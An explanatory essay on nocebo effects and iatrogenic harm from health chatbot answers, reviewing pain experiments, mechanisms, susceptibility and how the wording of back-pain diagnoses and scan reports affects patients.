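# Nocebo effects and iatrogenic harm from health chatbots

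## What a nocebo effect is, and how it differs from other harms of health advice

A nocebo effect is a worsening of symptoms caused by negative expectations, learning or context rather than by a drug, an injury or the disease itself. In the classic example, a volunteer is told that a tablet may cause nausea, takes it and feels real nausea, even though the tablet contains no active ingredient. Researchers know about these effects mainly from laboratory experiments and drug trials, where a doctor's remark, a consent form or a package leaflet creates the expectation. AI chatbots, which hundreds of millions of people now ask about their health, also give warnings to people who have symptoms. It is reasonable to infer from the older research that these warnings could make the symptoms worse, but there is little direct evidence from chatbot users.

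In an invented case, a 45-year-old woman has had an aching lower back for ten days, since moving some furniture. She has no fever or leg weakness and otherwise feels well. She describes all this to a chatbot and asks what is wrong. The chatbot has four facts to give her (the figures are rounded for illustration). In about one person in a hundred with pain like hers, the cause is serious, such as a fracture, an infection or a tumour. Most people are much better within six weeks. Moving about may hurt but does no damage. Numbness around the groin or trouble passing urine needs emergency care at once.

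The alarming answer opens with fracture, infection and tumour, and puts the chance of one of them at one in a hundred. It then mentions the people who are still in pain after six weeks, tells her to expect pain when she moves, though this does no damage, and ends with the two signs, including numbness, that call for the emergency department. The calm answer opens with the ninety-nine people in a hundred who have nothing serious, most of whom will be much better within six weeks. It tells her that moving is safe even when it hurts, and gives the same two emergency signs with the same urgency. Both answers are accurate. If the alarming answer makes her back hurt more that evening, although nothing in her back has changed, she has had a nocebo effect. Because the symptom is pain, researchers would call it nocebo hyperalgesia, an increase in felt pain while the painful stimulus stays the same.

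### The word and its relatives

W. P. Kennedy coined the term "nocebo" in 1961, from the Latin for "I shall harm", to match placebo, "I shall please". *The nocebo effect and its consequences for clinical trials and clinical practice* (Wartolowska, Colloca and Amanzio, 2023) quotes his surprise that so few people had noticed the opposite of the placebo effect. *The Nocebo Effect* (Colloca, 2023) opens with Kennedy wondering how many useful drugs researchers had discarded because the first trial happened to include many "nocebo reactors".

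Kennedy attributed the nocebo reaction to something in the patient. Later work attributes much of it to the patient's surroundings. The triggers Colloca lists include verbal suggestions, earlier bad experiences, the sight of other people suffering and the clinician's manner. This matters for the woman with the sore back, because rewording the answer would do little for her if the whole problem lay in her temperament.

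A placebo effect is the counterpart of a nocebo effect, an improvement that comes from positive expectations, learning or context. Wartolowska and colleagues warn against relying too much on this comparison, since the two effects seem to depend on partly different mechanisms. They also criticize the field's lack of a standard definition of the nocebo effect, and the definitions in use do vary considerably. *The nocebo effect as a source of bias* (Wartolowska, 2019) includes the absence of an improvement that the patient could have expected, so a back that takes eight weeks to recover when it would have taken five might count. *Risk factors associated with nocebo effects* distinguishes primary nocebo effects, where people expect the treatment itself to do harm, from nocebo side effects, where they expect it to help but also to cause side effects.

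A chatbot's answer about back pain can count as a nocebo even though it is not a treatment, according to the terminology of an expert panel convened by the European Headache Federation. *European Headache Federation recommendations for placebo and nocebo terminology* (Mitsikostas, Blease and colleagues, 2020) uses the noun "nocebo" for the trigger of a nocebo effect, which includes signals from the surrounding context, such as the side-effect list in a drug leaflet. It also lists the internet among the influences on what patients feel.

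Iatrogenic harm is a wider category that covers any harm health care or health advice causes. A wound infection after surgery is iatrogenic, and so is a panic that a careless remark sets off. Many nocebo effects are iatrogenic, but some have nothing to do with health care. Colloca mentions New Zealanders whose headaches researchers traced to the belief that wind turbines cause headaches. "Iatrogenic" comes from the Greek for physician, so applying it to a chatbot stretches the term a little, but the woman is asking for health advice and the chatbot is giving it.

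### Why effect and response must be kept apart

Suppose the woman reads the alarming answer and wakes the next day in more pain. That alone is weak evidence that the answer caused it, because back pain goes up and down whatever people read. The nocebo response is all the worsening that follows an inert treatment or message, including any that would have happened anyway. The nocebo effect is only the part caused by expectation, learning or context, and to identify it, researchers need to compare these people with others who received nothing.

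In a made-up example, 100 people with sore backs read the alarming answer, and 30 of them hurt more the next day. The nocebo response is 30 in 100. Of 100 similar people who read nothing, 20 hurt more. The nocebo effect is the difference, 10 in 100. Of another 100 who read the calm answer, 15 hurt more. The gap between the two answers is 15 in 100, which is bigger than the nocebo effect because it also includes the calm answer's benefit of 5 in 100. An experiment that compares only the two answers can therefore show that wording matters without showing that the alarming wording does harm.

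Researchers have applied the same subtraction to real data on improvements. In *Placebo Effect in the Treatment of Depression and Anxiety*, Kirsch describes an analysis he did with Guy Sapirstein, in which depressed patients on placebo improved 75% as much as those on antidepressants, and untreated patients improved 25% as much. So the placebo response was 75% of the improvement on antidepressants, the placebo effect was 50%, and the drug's own effect was the remaining 25%. Attributing the full 75% to expectation would overstate its effect by half. The exact split is uncertain, though, because the untreated patients came from psychotherapy studies rather than the drug trials.

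Nocebo research is more prone to this mistake than placebo research. *Experimental Assessment of Nocebo Effects and Nocebo Side Effects* argues that researchers widely accept the need for an untreated group when they study placebo effects, but recognise it less well when they study nocebo effects. Mitsikostas and colleagues cite a review of clinical trials in which the median share of placebo patients reporting adverse events was 49.1%. This figure measures the nocebo response and is easily mistaken for the nocebo effect. People who take no tablets also get headaches and upset stomachs over the months of a trial, so the figure doesn't show how many of the complaints expectation caused.

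A nocebo effect can also go unnoticed. People tend to consult a chatbot when their pain is at its worst, and it usually eases afterward. A group of readers could therefore improve after an alarming answer and still have suffered a nocebo effect, because they would have improved more without that answer.

The terminology is not fully settled. Of the headache federation's 17 panellists, 12 agreed to distinguish a nocebo effect from a nocebo response. Another member had left over the definitions, and one uses the two terms the other way round. *Nocebo effects in long-term health conditions*, a recent systematic review of experiments, uses the majority's distinction.

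### Other harms that look similar

Health advice can hurt people without any nocebo effect, most clearly when the advice is wrong. Live Science's *Man sought diet advice from ChatGPT* recounts a case that doctors published in August 2025. A 60-year-old man had read about the dangers of table salt, which is sodium chloride, and decided to cut chloride from his diet. He consulted ChatGPT and came away believing that he could replace chloride with bromide. After using sodium bromide bought online for three months, he arrived at an emergency department convinced that his neighbour was poisoning him. He became more paranoid, hallucinated, tried to escape and was placed under an involuntary psychiatric hold. He improved after treatment with fluids, electrolytes and an antipsychotic. Doctors diagnosed bromism, a type of poisoning that became rare after American regulators removed bromide from over-the-counter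 medicines.

His doctors never saw the conversation, so nobody knows what ChatGPT told him. When they asked an older version, ChatGPT 3.5, what can replace chloride, its answer included bromide and said that context matters, but gave no specific health warning. Whatever ChatGPT told him, the bromide poisoned him even though he expected the change to do him good, so expectation did not cause his illness.

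Wrong advice can also harm people by reassuring them too much. Fierce Healthcare's *OpenAI makes Health in ChatGPT widely available, moving deeper into consumer health* reports on a Florida man who is suing OpenAI, alleging that ChatGPT's recommendations delayed his care for a pulmonary embolism, a blood clot in the lung. If he is right, the clot and the delay caused his injury. The calm answer about back pain would be dangerous in the same way if it left out the two emergency signs.

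Health advice can also cause distress without new symptoms. The woman might read the alarming answer and spend the evening afraid that she has a tumour, while her back aches exactly as it did before. This is an iatrogenic harm, but not a nocebo effect, because her symptoms haven't worsened. Distress can easily lead to a nocebo effect, however, since fear can make pain worse. In some people, it also develops into cyberchondria, which is repeated and distressing health searching that they cannot stop.

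Blaming a treatment for a symptom that one would have had anyway is harder to tell from a nocebo effect. Statins, the cholesterol-lowering drugs, have a reputation for causing muscle pain, but many people of the age at which doctors prescribe them already have aching muscles. Colloca describes a trial of 10,180 people with high blood pressure who took either atorvastatin or a placebo without knowing which. The statin did not increase muscle complaints during this blinded phase. Complaints were more common among statin users only later, when participants were no longer randomised and both they and their doctors knew who was on the drug. Knowledge of the drug therefore seems to have mattered more than its chemistry. The trial cannot show whether that knowledge made muscles hurt, which would be a nocebo effect, or led people to notice, report and blame an ache they already had. Wartolowska and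 colleagues include misattributed symptoms in their account of nocebo effects. The narrower definition excludes them because the symptom itself is no worse.

Fear can change people's behaviour by leading them to seek care they do not need. After reading about tumours, the woman spends a night in an emergency department and pays for an unnecessary scan. She loses time, money and sleep, and the scan may show a harmless abnormality that leads to further tests. All of this can happen without any change in her pain.

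### When several happen at once

Real cases are seldom so easy to classify. In 2007 GlaxoSmithKline moved production of Eltroxin, a thyroid hormone tablet, from Canada to Germany. It was the only such tablet that New Zealand's government funded, so patients there had no obvious alternative. According to Colloca, the active ingredient came from the same Austrian source as before, but the new tablets differed in colour, size, markings, taste and how fast they dissolved on the tongue. New Zealand had recorded 14 reports of side effects in the previous 30 years. It recorded more than 1,400 in the 18 months after the switch, about 2,000 times the earlier yearly rate.

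Some of these patients probably did feel worse because they distrusted the new tablet, which would be a nocebo effect. But an underactive thyroid itself causes tiredness and weight gain, and people who had lived with both for years could now blame the tablet. Others may have been worried but no more ill than before. Some of the rise in reports must be due to publicity, since people are more likely to file a complaint about a tablet when they hear it is under suspicion. A few patients might have absorbed the reformulated tablet differently, which would be a pharmacological effect. A count of reports cannot separate these possibilities, though blood tests and a comparison group could begin to do so.

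The woman with the sore back could develop the same mix of problems in one evening. She could end up frightened, in more pain, blaming the ibuprofen for her queasy stomach, and on her way to a scan. A doctor who saw her the next morning would have no way to separate the causes.

### How a chatbot produces its answer, and how many people ask

A chatbot runs on a large language model (LLM). Developers first train the model on an enormous amount of text to predict the next fragment of a word. They then train it further towards answers that human raters, or scoring rules based on their judgements, prefer. When the woman types her question, the model computes a probability for every possible next fragment, picks one, adds it to the text and repeats the process until the answer is complete. The choice is usually partly random, so the same question can get two differently worded answers. The probabilities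 also depend on everything she typed, so an anxious question can get a different answer from a neutral one.

Doctors help with the further training. OpenAI's *Improving health intelligence in ChatGPT* (2026) describes a network of more than 260 physicians who have reviewed over 700,000 example answers. Their comments become criteria for judging whether an answer is accurate, safe, clear, complete, "appropriately cautious" and useful. The company also reports that the share of health answers with a flagged factual problem fell by 71% in two months. Fewer errors should mean fewer cases like the bromide poisoning, but correcting errors would not change the alarming answer on back pain, which has none. A physician who rates that answer also does not find out how the reader's back felt afterwards.

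OpenAI's *AI as a Healthcare Ally* (2026) reported in January that more than 40 million people a day were asking ChatGPT about health, and that health care made up over 5% of all its messages. By July, OpenAI's count of people asking health questions each week had passed 300 million, up from 230 million in January, according to Fierce Healthcare. Many of these questions are about someone else. OpenAI estimated that Americans sent over 40 million messages a week in October about another person's care, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI brings free ChatGPT workshops to caregivers in five US cities* (2026). Even if only one in a thousand of the 300 million weekly users had a nocebo effect, that would be 300,000 people a week. The one in a thousand is a guess, and nobody has measured the true rate.

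Independent surveys found lower use than OpenAI's own survey, in which three in five American adults had used AI tools for their health within three months. KFF's *1 in 3 Adults Are Turning to AI Chatbots for Health Information* (2026) found 32% over a whole year, and HealthDay's *One in Four Use AI for Health Information* (2026) reports a quarter, from a West Health-Gallup survey of more than 5,500 adults in late 2025. EMARKETER's *Consumers are skipping AI chatbots for health advice* summarises a Pew survey from October 2025, in which 59% of adults never used chatbots for health information and about 40% did at least now and then, including 7% who did so often or extremely often. The surveys asked different questions, which must explain part of the spread, but a quarter to two-fifths of American adults looks like a fair estimate for at least occasional use.

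Pew Research Center surveyed 3,488 American adults in June for *From Diagnoses to Treatments, Why Americans Use AI Chatbots for Health* (2026). A quarter of them said they ever use chatbots to work out what is causing their symptoms, and 15% said they use them to help decide whether to see a doctor.

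## How expecting harm makes pain and other symptoms worse

Chatbots answer questions about symptoms in words, and laboratory experiments show that words alone can increase pain. According to *How Negative Experience Influences the Brain* (Thomaidou, Peerdeman and colleagues, 2021), people learn nocebo effects through verbal suggestion, conditioning, in which a person has previously felt pain after something, and observational learning, in which a person sees it hurt someone else. In ordinary life these routes combine. A woman with a sore back who reads an alarming answer from a chatbot may also remember an earlier injury of her own and a father who never recovered from his.

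### Hearing that something will hurt

Coleshill, Sharpe and Colagiuri (2021) tested the effect of words alone in *No evidence that attentional bias towards pain-related words*. They gave Sydney students a nasal spray of salt water with a trace of alcohol, and told some of them that it was naloxone and would increase their pain. Other students got no spray. A plate on the skin then warmed by half a degree Celsius per second until the student pressed a button. In some trials, students pressed it when the heat began to hurt, and in others when it became unbearable.

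After the short warning, heat began to hurt at a temperature 2.9°C lower than before, compared with a drop of 0.9°C among students without a spray. The gap corresponds to an effect size d of 0.79, where d is the difference between two conditions divided by the standard deviation, and researchers usually call 0.2 small and 0.8 large. The highest temperature the warned students could bear also fell by 1.25°C, but it barely changed in the untreated group. An equally short message led another group to believe the same spray was the anaesthetic lidocaine, but they got no measurable relief.

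### Learning from one's own pain

In conditioning, a person learns from experience that a cue is followed by pain or relief, and the cue alone later changes what they feel. *How to prevent, minimize, or extinguish nocebo effects in pain* (Manaï, van Middendorp and colleagues, 2019) describes newborns who had repeated heel pricks in their first day or so of life and began to show signs of pain when staff only cleaned their skin. Some adults who have had chemotherapy feel sick when they enter the hospital.

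People can be conditioned to feel more pain without noticing it. In *Nocebo hyperalgesia can be induced by classical conditioning without involvement of expectancy*, Bajcar, Adamczyk and colleagues (2020) gave healthy women 72 electric shocks, each after a blue or an orange screen. For one group of 31, one colour always came before the stronger shocks, but nobody told them so. When all the shocks were later made equally strong, these women still rated the ones after that colour as slightly more painful, by 0.2 points on a scale from 0 to 10. Only 12 of the 31 said afterwards that they had noticed the link, and their nocebo effect was no larger than the others'. *Classical conditioning without verbal suggestions elicits placebo analgesia and nocebo hyperalgesia* reports a similar rise of 0.35 points from conditioning alone.

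Bajcar and colleagues told another group from the start about the link between the colours and the shocks, then told them just before the test that the colours no longer meant anything. These women had felt the same shocks during training but showed no nocebo effect, apparently because the accurate explanation had undone what they learned from the shocks.

### Watching and reading about others

The evidence on observational learning is weaker. *Learning pain from others* (Meeuwis, Wasylewski and colleagues, 2023) pooled 17 studies in which volunteers typically watched somebody rate pain as high after one cue and low after another. When the volunteers then experienced the cues, the standardised difference in their own pain was 0.44. In the studies that set out to produce a nocebo effect, the difference was only 0.15, which was not statistically significant, and the pattern of results suggested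 that some unsuccessful studies had gone unpublished.

Most of the experiments compared a high-pain cue with a low-pain cue and had no neutral one, so they cannot separate added pain from relief. Comparing only an alarming answer with a calm one has the same problem. In one of the few studies with a group that had observed nobody, only the high-pain cue had an effect. It is therefore too early to conclude that people learn relief from others but not pain.

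Meeuwis and colleagues also count reading about other people's pain as observational learning, but only one of the studies they found tested this. If such reading can produce a nocebo effect, a chatbot could cause one by describing how badly others with the same symptom have fared, even without predicting anything about the reader.

### How much words do without experience

Because a chatbot supplies only words, it matters whether verbal suggestion can produce nocebo effects without conditioning. The answer seems to depend on the symptom. For itch, *Role of Conditioning and Verbal Suggestion in Placebo and Nocebo Effects* reports that suggestion combined with conditioning produced a clear nocebo effect, suggestion alone fell just short of statistical significance (p = 0.063), and conditioning alone had no detectable effect. Pain may require less conditioning. Manaï and colleagues cite an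 experiment with electric shocks in which suggestion worked as well as conditioning, perhaps because people see a shock as a threat without being trained to. *Placebo and Nocebo Effects Across Symptoms* likewise suggests that verbal suggestion alone produces nocebo effects on pain more reliably than it produces placebo effects.

Across experiments, words alone have a moderate effect, larger than conditioning alone but smaller than the two combined. A chatbot's answer therefore probably has a weaker effect than a laboratory procedure that pairs warnings with real pain. But people who ask about pain have usually already felt a lot of it. The woman with the sore back has felt a twinge every time she bent over for ten days, and an answer telling her to expect pain when she moves would build on that experience. Nobody has tested whether this makes a chatbot's warning as strong as the combined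 procedure.

### A comparison of expected harm and expected relief

Kunkel, Schmidt and colleagues (2025), in *Nocebo effects are stronger and more persistent than placebo effects*, used the combined procedure on 104 healthy people in Essen, aged 18 to 36. They attached an electrode and a heat plate to each person's forearm and told them that the electrical stimulation would increase pain, reduce it or leave it unchanged, depending on its frequency. The stimulation actually had no effect on pain. A red cross on a screen indicated the frequency that supposedly increased pain, a green one the frequency that supposedly reduced it, and a yellow one the neutral frequency.

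The training made this story look true. The researchers had first found the temperatures that each person rated 40, 60 and 80 on a scale from 0 (not painful at all) to 100 (unbearably painful). They then secretly followed the green cross with the heat that person had rated 40, the yellow cross with the heat rated 60 and the red cross with the heat rated 80, usually twelve times each. In the test that followed, they used the heat rated 60 for every colour.

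People rated the same heat 11.3 points higher after a red cross than after a yellow one, a nocebo effect (d = 1.46). They rated it 4.2 points lower after a green cross than after the yellow one, a placebo effect (d = 0.38). A week later, 98 of them took the test again without repeating the training. The nocebo effect was still 8.9 points, and the placebo effect was 4.6 points.

Part of the imbalance arose during training. Although the researchers had set the hot and mild temperatures equally far from the middle one, people rated the hot stimuli 33 points above it and the mild ones only 23 below. The nocebo effect was still larger after the researchers statistically corrected for this difference. Everyone received both the words and the training, so the experiment cannot show how much the words contributed.

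Stated expectations did not predict the effect. Before the test, people expected more relief from the green cross than worsening from the red one, but they then felt more worsening than relief. Those who expected the most worsening did not have reliably larger nocebo effects on either day. By the second test, the average expectation of worsening had dropped below its pre-training level, although most of the nocebo effect remained. The questionnaire may partly explain this, because people rated how much worsening they expected from 0 to 10, rather than how much pain they expected on the scale they used for the heat.

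Bajcar and colleagues also found no link between expected and felt pain, but Rubanets, Łaska and colleagues (2026), in *Verbal modeling, counterconditioning, and operant conditioning are effective in nocebo hyperalgesia attenuation*, found that their training affected pain through expectations. Until researchers resolve this disagreement, people's stated expectations are a poor substitute for measurements of what they feel.

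People who rated the experimenter as more competent (an average of ratings such as confident, intelligent and skilful) showed larger nocebo effects on the first day. Kunkel and colleagues suggest that a competent manner makes a warning more convincing. If so, a chatbot that sounds expert could make a needless warning cause more pain, though they studied only human experimenters. The nocebo effects might also have raised the ratings, because participants rated the experimenter at the end of the session, when those who had felt the bogus device "work" had reason to think well of the person running it. The association was modest. Together with all the other measures in the analysis, competence explained about a tenth of the variation between people, and it did not predict nocebo effects a week later.

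### Pain as a weighted average

Many researchers make sense of such results by treating perception as an estimate that combines the signal from the body with a prediction. The more reliable of the two gets more weight. In its simplest form:

felt pain = (weight of expectation × expected pain + weight of signal × bodily signal) ÷ (sum of the two weights)

Suppose someone expects pain of 80, the signal from their body corresponds to 60, and the signal has three times the weight of the expectation. The pain they feel is the weighted average, (1 × 80 + 3 × 60) ÷ 4 = 65. If they had expected 60, they would have felt 60, so expecting more pain added five points without any change in the body. These numbers are illustrative, and nobody can measure such weights directly in a real patient.

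The formula also implies that expectation matters more when the signal is vague. If the weights were equal, for example, the same person would feel pain of 70. A dull ache that comes and goes is a vaguer signal than heat from a laboratory plate, so expectation could in principle influence everyday symptoms more easily than the pain in these experiments.

The results from Essen suggest that people give expected harm more weight than expected relief. Suppose the training led people to expect the changes they had just felt, a rise of 33 points after red and a fall of 23 after green. The nocebo effect of 11.3 points is then about a third of the expected change, while the placebo effect of 4.2 points is less than a fifth. This calculation is rough, but it agrees with the evolutionary explanation that Kunkel and colleagues favour, which is that overreacting to a possible threat was safer for our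 ancestors than missing a real one.

The model can also explain why nocebo effects last. A person who expects pain of 80 and feels 65 was partly right, so they have little reason to drop the expectation altogether. In the Essen study, the only measure that predicted a person's nocebo effect after a week was their effect on the first day, and the prediction was weak.

In this model an "expectation" need not be a conscious belief, so the model can account for people whose stated expectations do not match their pain. This flexibility is also a weakness, because if the prediction can be unconscious and the weights can differ from person to person, almost any result will fit unless researchers measure both separately.

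### Anxiety, stress hormones and cholecystokinin

The best-known biological account starts with anticipatory anxiety, the dread of pain to come. This anxiety activates the body's stress-hormone axis, in which the brain's hypothalamus prompts the pituitary gland to release the hormone ACTH, which prompts the adrenal glands to release cortisol. It also activates cholecystokinin, a small protein-like molecule that carries signals between nerve cells.

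Benedetti and colleagues used drugs to separate these two pathways, in an experiment described by Colloca and by Thomaidou and colleagues. Benedetti's team caused pain in healthy volunteers' arms by restricting the blood supply, then gave three groups an inert pill and warned them that it would make the pain worse. One group also received salt water through a drip, another received proglumide, which blocks cholecystokinin, and the third received the anti-anxiety drug diazepam. For comparison, a fourth group received salt water but no pill.

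| What people received with the warning | Extra pain | Rise in ACTH and cortisol |
|---|---|---|
| Inert pill and salt water | Yes | Yes |
| Inert pill and proglumide | Blocked | Yes |
| Inert pill and diazepam | Blocked | Blocked |

Diazepam stopped both the extra pain and the rise in hormones, which suggests that anxiety drives both. Proglumide, which blocks cholecystokinin, stopped the extra pain but left the hormones high. The hormones therefore cannot have caused that pain on their own, and cholecystokinin seems to have been necessary for it. According to Manaï and colleagues, cholecystokinin acts on nerve pathways that run down from the periaqueductal grey, a midbrain region that helps control how strongly pain signals get through. It also counteracts the body's own opioids.

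Anxiety cannot be the whole explanation, however. Coleshill and colleagues measured anxiety before and after their warning about the nasal spray, and it did not rise, although the nocebo effect was large. The students also did not start paying more attention to pain-related words, as they should have if anxiety works by making people watch for pain. In the experiment with coloured screens, fear of the next shock did not predict the nocebo effect. A questionnaire could miss a few seconds of dread, but the simpler explanation is that anxiety is only one way to produce a nocebo effect.

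Thomaidou and colleagues also describe an experiment at high altitude, where thin air gives many people headaches. Before the trip, researchers gave a negative suggestion to one participant, who passed it on to 35 others. At 3,500 metres, these people had more headaches, and worse ones, than 38 people who had not heard the suggestion. Their saliva also showed larger increases in prostaglandins, chemicals that contribute to this kind of headache. Aspirin relieved headaches and reduced prostaglandins in both groups, but a placebo did so only in people who had heard the suggestion.

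At 1,500 metres, where the air is not thin enough to cause headaches, the same procedure produced neither headaches nor extra prostaglandins. The rumour amplified a process that the altitude had started, but could not start it alone. People who hear a rumour may differ from those who don't, so the comparison is weaker than one between randomly assigned groups. But the finding is directly relevant to health chatbots, because most people who describe a symptom to one already have something that a nocebo effect could amplify.

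### What scans show in the brain and spinal cord

Brain scans during nocebo hyperalgesia show more activity in several areas that also respond to ordinary pain, including the insula and the anterior cingulate cortex, and often in the amygdala, which is involved in fear. In one study that Thomaidou and colleagues review, researchers told volunteers that an inert cream contained capsaicin, the substance that makes chillies burn, and would increase their pain. Heat then produced a signal in the spinal cord, on the same side of the body as the heat, that was stronger and rose earlier than with a control cream. The signal was in largely the same place as the normal response to heat.

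A later study located the effect in almost the same place. Volunteers who believed that the inert cream was expensive had a larger nocebo effect than those who believed it was cheap. Activity in the periaqueductal grey was linked to activity in both the spinal cord and part of the anterior cingulate cortex, and the strength of the link varied with the size of the nocebo effect. This fits the idea that the brain adjusts pain signals before they reach it.

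A warning can also keep pain from easing. Repeated heat normally hurts less from one session to the next. In another experiment, researchers told people that they would become more sensitive over eight sessions, and their pain did not fade as it did in a group that received no warning.

These findings should be read with caution because Thomaidou and colleagues found only 22 studies, with very different methods and few replications, and excluded any that had failed to produce a nocebo effect. The studies also contradict one another on basic points, such as whether activity in the periaqueductal grey falls or rises after a negative suggestion.

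### People who are already ill

Most of these volunteers were young and healthy, unlike many of the people who ask for health advice. *Nocebo effects in long-term health conditions* brings together 13 experiments on people with chronic pain, asthma, Parkinson's disease and other long-term illnesses. It classes nine as showing a significant nocebo effect, one as partly showing it and three as showing no clear effect. This count slightly overstates the evidence. In one of the nine, psychiatric patients who had received detailed information about side effects reported fewer of them than patients who had not. Another asked people to imagine taking a fictitious medicine, so it measured what they blamed for a symptom rather than how bad the symptom was.

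The more convincing experiments changed a symptom directly. Women with irritable bowel syndrome felt more pain from pressure in the bowel after a negative suggestion. People with eczema itched more when they believed salt water was an allergen. People with chronic neck pain did not improve when researchers had led them to expect a poor result from treatment, although their disability and range of movement were no worse than other patients'.

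Other attempts to induce nocebo effects failed or had mixed results. An alarming briefing about the side effects of acupuncture did not significantly increase complaints or pain among 152 people with chronic low back pain. A negative suggestion had no overall effect on tremor in one group of people with Parkinson's disease, but in another group it affected a movement task when they were off their medication. Several of the experiments that found an effect had fewer than 20 participants, and none of the 13 experiments covered heart disease or diabetes. The experiments show that nocebo effects occur in people with chronic illnesses, but not how often or how strongly.

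### Who is most susceptible

The most consistent risk factor is a bad experience with an earlier treatment. People who were made ill by one treatment are more likely to feel ill on the next. *Risk factors associated with nocebo effects*, which draws on 43 earlier reviews, ranks negative expectations and learning among the most important influences. It also lists anxiety, pessimism and catastrophising (dwelling on pain, magnifying its threat and feeling helpless about it), and reports that nocebo effects are stronger in patients than in healthy people.

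Personality has predicted nocebo effects less reliably in individual experiments. Kunkel and colleagues measured anxiety, stress and catastrophising, and none predicted the nocebo effect. Bajcar and colleagues recruited women with either very high or very low fear of pain and found no difference in the nocebo effect between the two groups. But both teams excluded people with psychiatric disorders, and Bajcar and colleagues also excluded anyone with symptoms of anxiety or depression. Experiments like these therefore leave out many of the people anxiety would be most likely to affect.

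Among people with chronic pain, nocebo effects were stronger in those who worried about having an illness and in those who tended to experience ordinary bodily sensations as intense and disturbing. These people may be among the most eager to ask a chatbot about a symptom, though the experiments did not measure this.

Studies disagree on whether women are more susceptible to nocebo effects. The review of reviews repeatedly found that they are, but Manaï and colleagues note that most research finds no significant difference between the sexes. They also describe a nausea experiment in which women responded more strongly to conditioning than to words, whereas men responded more strongly to words. Researchers cannot yet use questionnaires or demographic categories to predict whom a warning will harm.

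### Whether people feel more pain or only report more

Nearly all of this evidence relies on people's own reports of their pain. Bräscher, Kleinböhl and colleagues (2017), in *Differential Classical Conditioning of the Nocebo Effect*, point out that researchers usually measure nocebo effects by subjective ratings alone. A volunteer who has just heard that a red cross means more pain knows which answer the experimenter is looking for. In Essen, the experimenter even sat across the table. Politeness might also explain why people who thought highly of the experimenter had larger nocebo effects, since they may have been more willing to report what they had been told to expect. Asking volunteers to press a button when heat becomes painful is as open to this bias as asking them for a number.

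Several results are hard to explain as people saying what they think researchers want to hear. Most of the women who learned the link between colour and shock without being told about it could not say what the link was, so they had no obvious answer to give, yet their nocebo effect was as large as that of the women who could. Proglumide, which blocks cholecystokinin, removed the extra pain, and there is no obvious reason why it should make people less eager to please. The spinal cord's response to heat grew stronger after a warning. Among people with asthma, a harmless smell that researchers described as harmful raised the level of nitric oxide in the breath, a sign of inflamed airways.

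These results don't show that people feel the whole effect they report. Without knowing the link, the women reported a rise in pain of only a fiftieth of the scale, much smaller than the effects researchers get when they announce what is coming. The people with asthma breathed out as forcefully as before, and across the experiments on long-term conditions, ratings changed more reliably than bodily measurements. Pain is a feeling, though, so a change in it need not show up in a breathing test or in how far someone can turn their neck. The most reasonable conclusion is that expecting harm really makes people feel worse, and that ratings overstate the effect by an amount nobody has measured.

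## How the wording of a diagnosis or scan affects people in pain

If the woman with the sore back has a scan and the report mentions a disc bulge, she will probably conclude that the bulge is causing her pain, although disc bulges are very common in people whose backs don't hurt. *Effect of diagnostic labelling on management intentions for non-specific low back pain* (O'Keeffe, Ferreira and colleagues, 2022) cites a review of 3,310 people without pain, in which 30% of 20-year-olds, 60% of 50-year-olds and 84% of 80-year-olds had a disc bulge. At 45, she had a roughly even chance of having one before her pain began.

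Researchers testing whether words like "disc bulge" harm people find clear effects when they ask participants to imagine having back pain and say what they would want done about it. Results are much less consistent when researchers follow real patients and ask how much pain they are in.

### Why pain is a poor guide to damage

Nerve endings in the back respond to pressure, heat and the chemicals that inflammation releases, but the spinal cord and brain strengthen or weaken these signals before a person feels pain. Pain therefore doesn't directly reflect tissue damage, so an injury can be painless, and pain can outlast the injury that started it. According to O'Keeffe and colleagues, doctors cannot identify a specific structural cause in 90% to 95% of low back pain. A muscle, joint or disc may well be the source, but the available tests cannot reliably show which.

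Scans do explain some people's pain. For *Effects of Diagnostic Information, Per Se, on Patient Outcomes in Acute Radiculopathy* (2008), Ash, Modic and colleagues scanned 246 people in Ohio whose back pain or radiculopathy had begun within the previous three weeks. In radiculopathy, an irritated nerve root causes symptoms such as pain down the leg. Of the people with radiculopathy, 23% had severe compression of a nerve root, compared with 3% of those with back pain alone. But herniated discs were nearly as common in people with back pain alone (57%) as in those with radiculopathy (65%).

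### Catastrophising and the fear-avoidance model

Some people respond to pain, or to a word like "degeneration", by catastrophising, which researchers usually measure with the Pain Catastrophizing Scale. People rate from 0 to 4 how often they have each of 13 thoughts and feelings when in pain, such as "It's terrible and I think it's never going to get any better". The total runs from 0 to 52. The Sydney patients in *Effect of Intensive Patient Education vs Placebo Patient Education on Outcomes*, by Traeger, Lee and colleagues, averaged about 19 two weeks into an episode of back pain. Patients at specialist clinics for chronic pain typically score higher.

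People with high scores are not necessarily exaggerating. Someone whose back has hurt for ten years may think it will never get better because it hasn't so far.

The fear-avoidance model describes how such thoughts could turn a few bad weeks into a lasting disability. The woman learns that her spine is "degenerating" and takes every twinge as a sign of further damage. This frightens her, so she stops bending and lifting, gives up her walks and takes time off work. Resting may feel better for a day or two, but over several weeks she becomes weaker and stiffer, and she has less to take her mind off her back. Soon she can do less, and what she does hurts more. She takes this as proof that her back is damaged, and the cycle repeats. Avoiding movement also prolongs the fear, because someone who never bends cannot find out that bending is safe. According to the model, people who do not see their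 pain as a threat keep moving and usually recover.

*Using medical storytelling to communicate problems and solutions* (Murphy, Justice and Borkan, 2023) illustrates the effect of a diagnosis's wording with the story of identical twins who hurt their backs lifting the same footlocker. One twin's doctor orders an X-ray, blames two degenerative discs and tells him to stay off work. He gives up physical therapy because he thinks exercise is aggravating his discs, panics when he reads his MRI report online, and has an operation that leaves him on opioids and disability payments. The other twin's doctor explains that his pain is "mechanical" and almost always gets better. That twin returns to his normal job after three weeks of light duties.

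The twins are composites of patients the doctors had treated, so their story is not evidence. It also involves more than words, since the first twin had injections, surgery and many months off work. A more serious problem for the model is that a correlation between fear and disability cannot show which came first, because people in severe pain have more to fear and more reason to rest. Trials of pain education have tried a better test, which is to reduce the fear and see whether the pain falls too.

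### What radiologists write and what patients make of it

Radiologists seldom point out which of their findings are harmless. In *Are clinically unimportant findings qualified as benign in lumbar spine imaging reports?*, Farmer, Haas and colleagues (2024) examined 262 Australian reports on scans for back pain, none with a serious finding. They judged 57% of the 3,598 findings to be probably unimportant. When radiologists reported one of these as present, they called it normal or benign only 18% of the time. They mentioned disc bulges 174 times in the MRI reports and called five of them benign. A typical MRI report contained 16 findings, so a patient who reads one online has many findings to look up.

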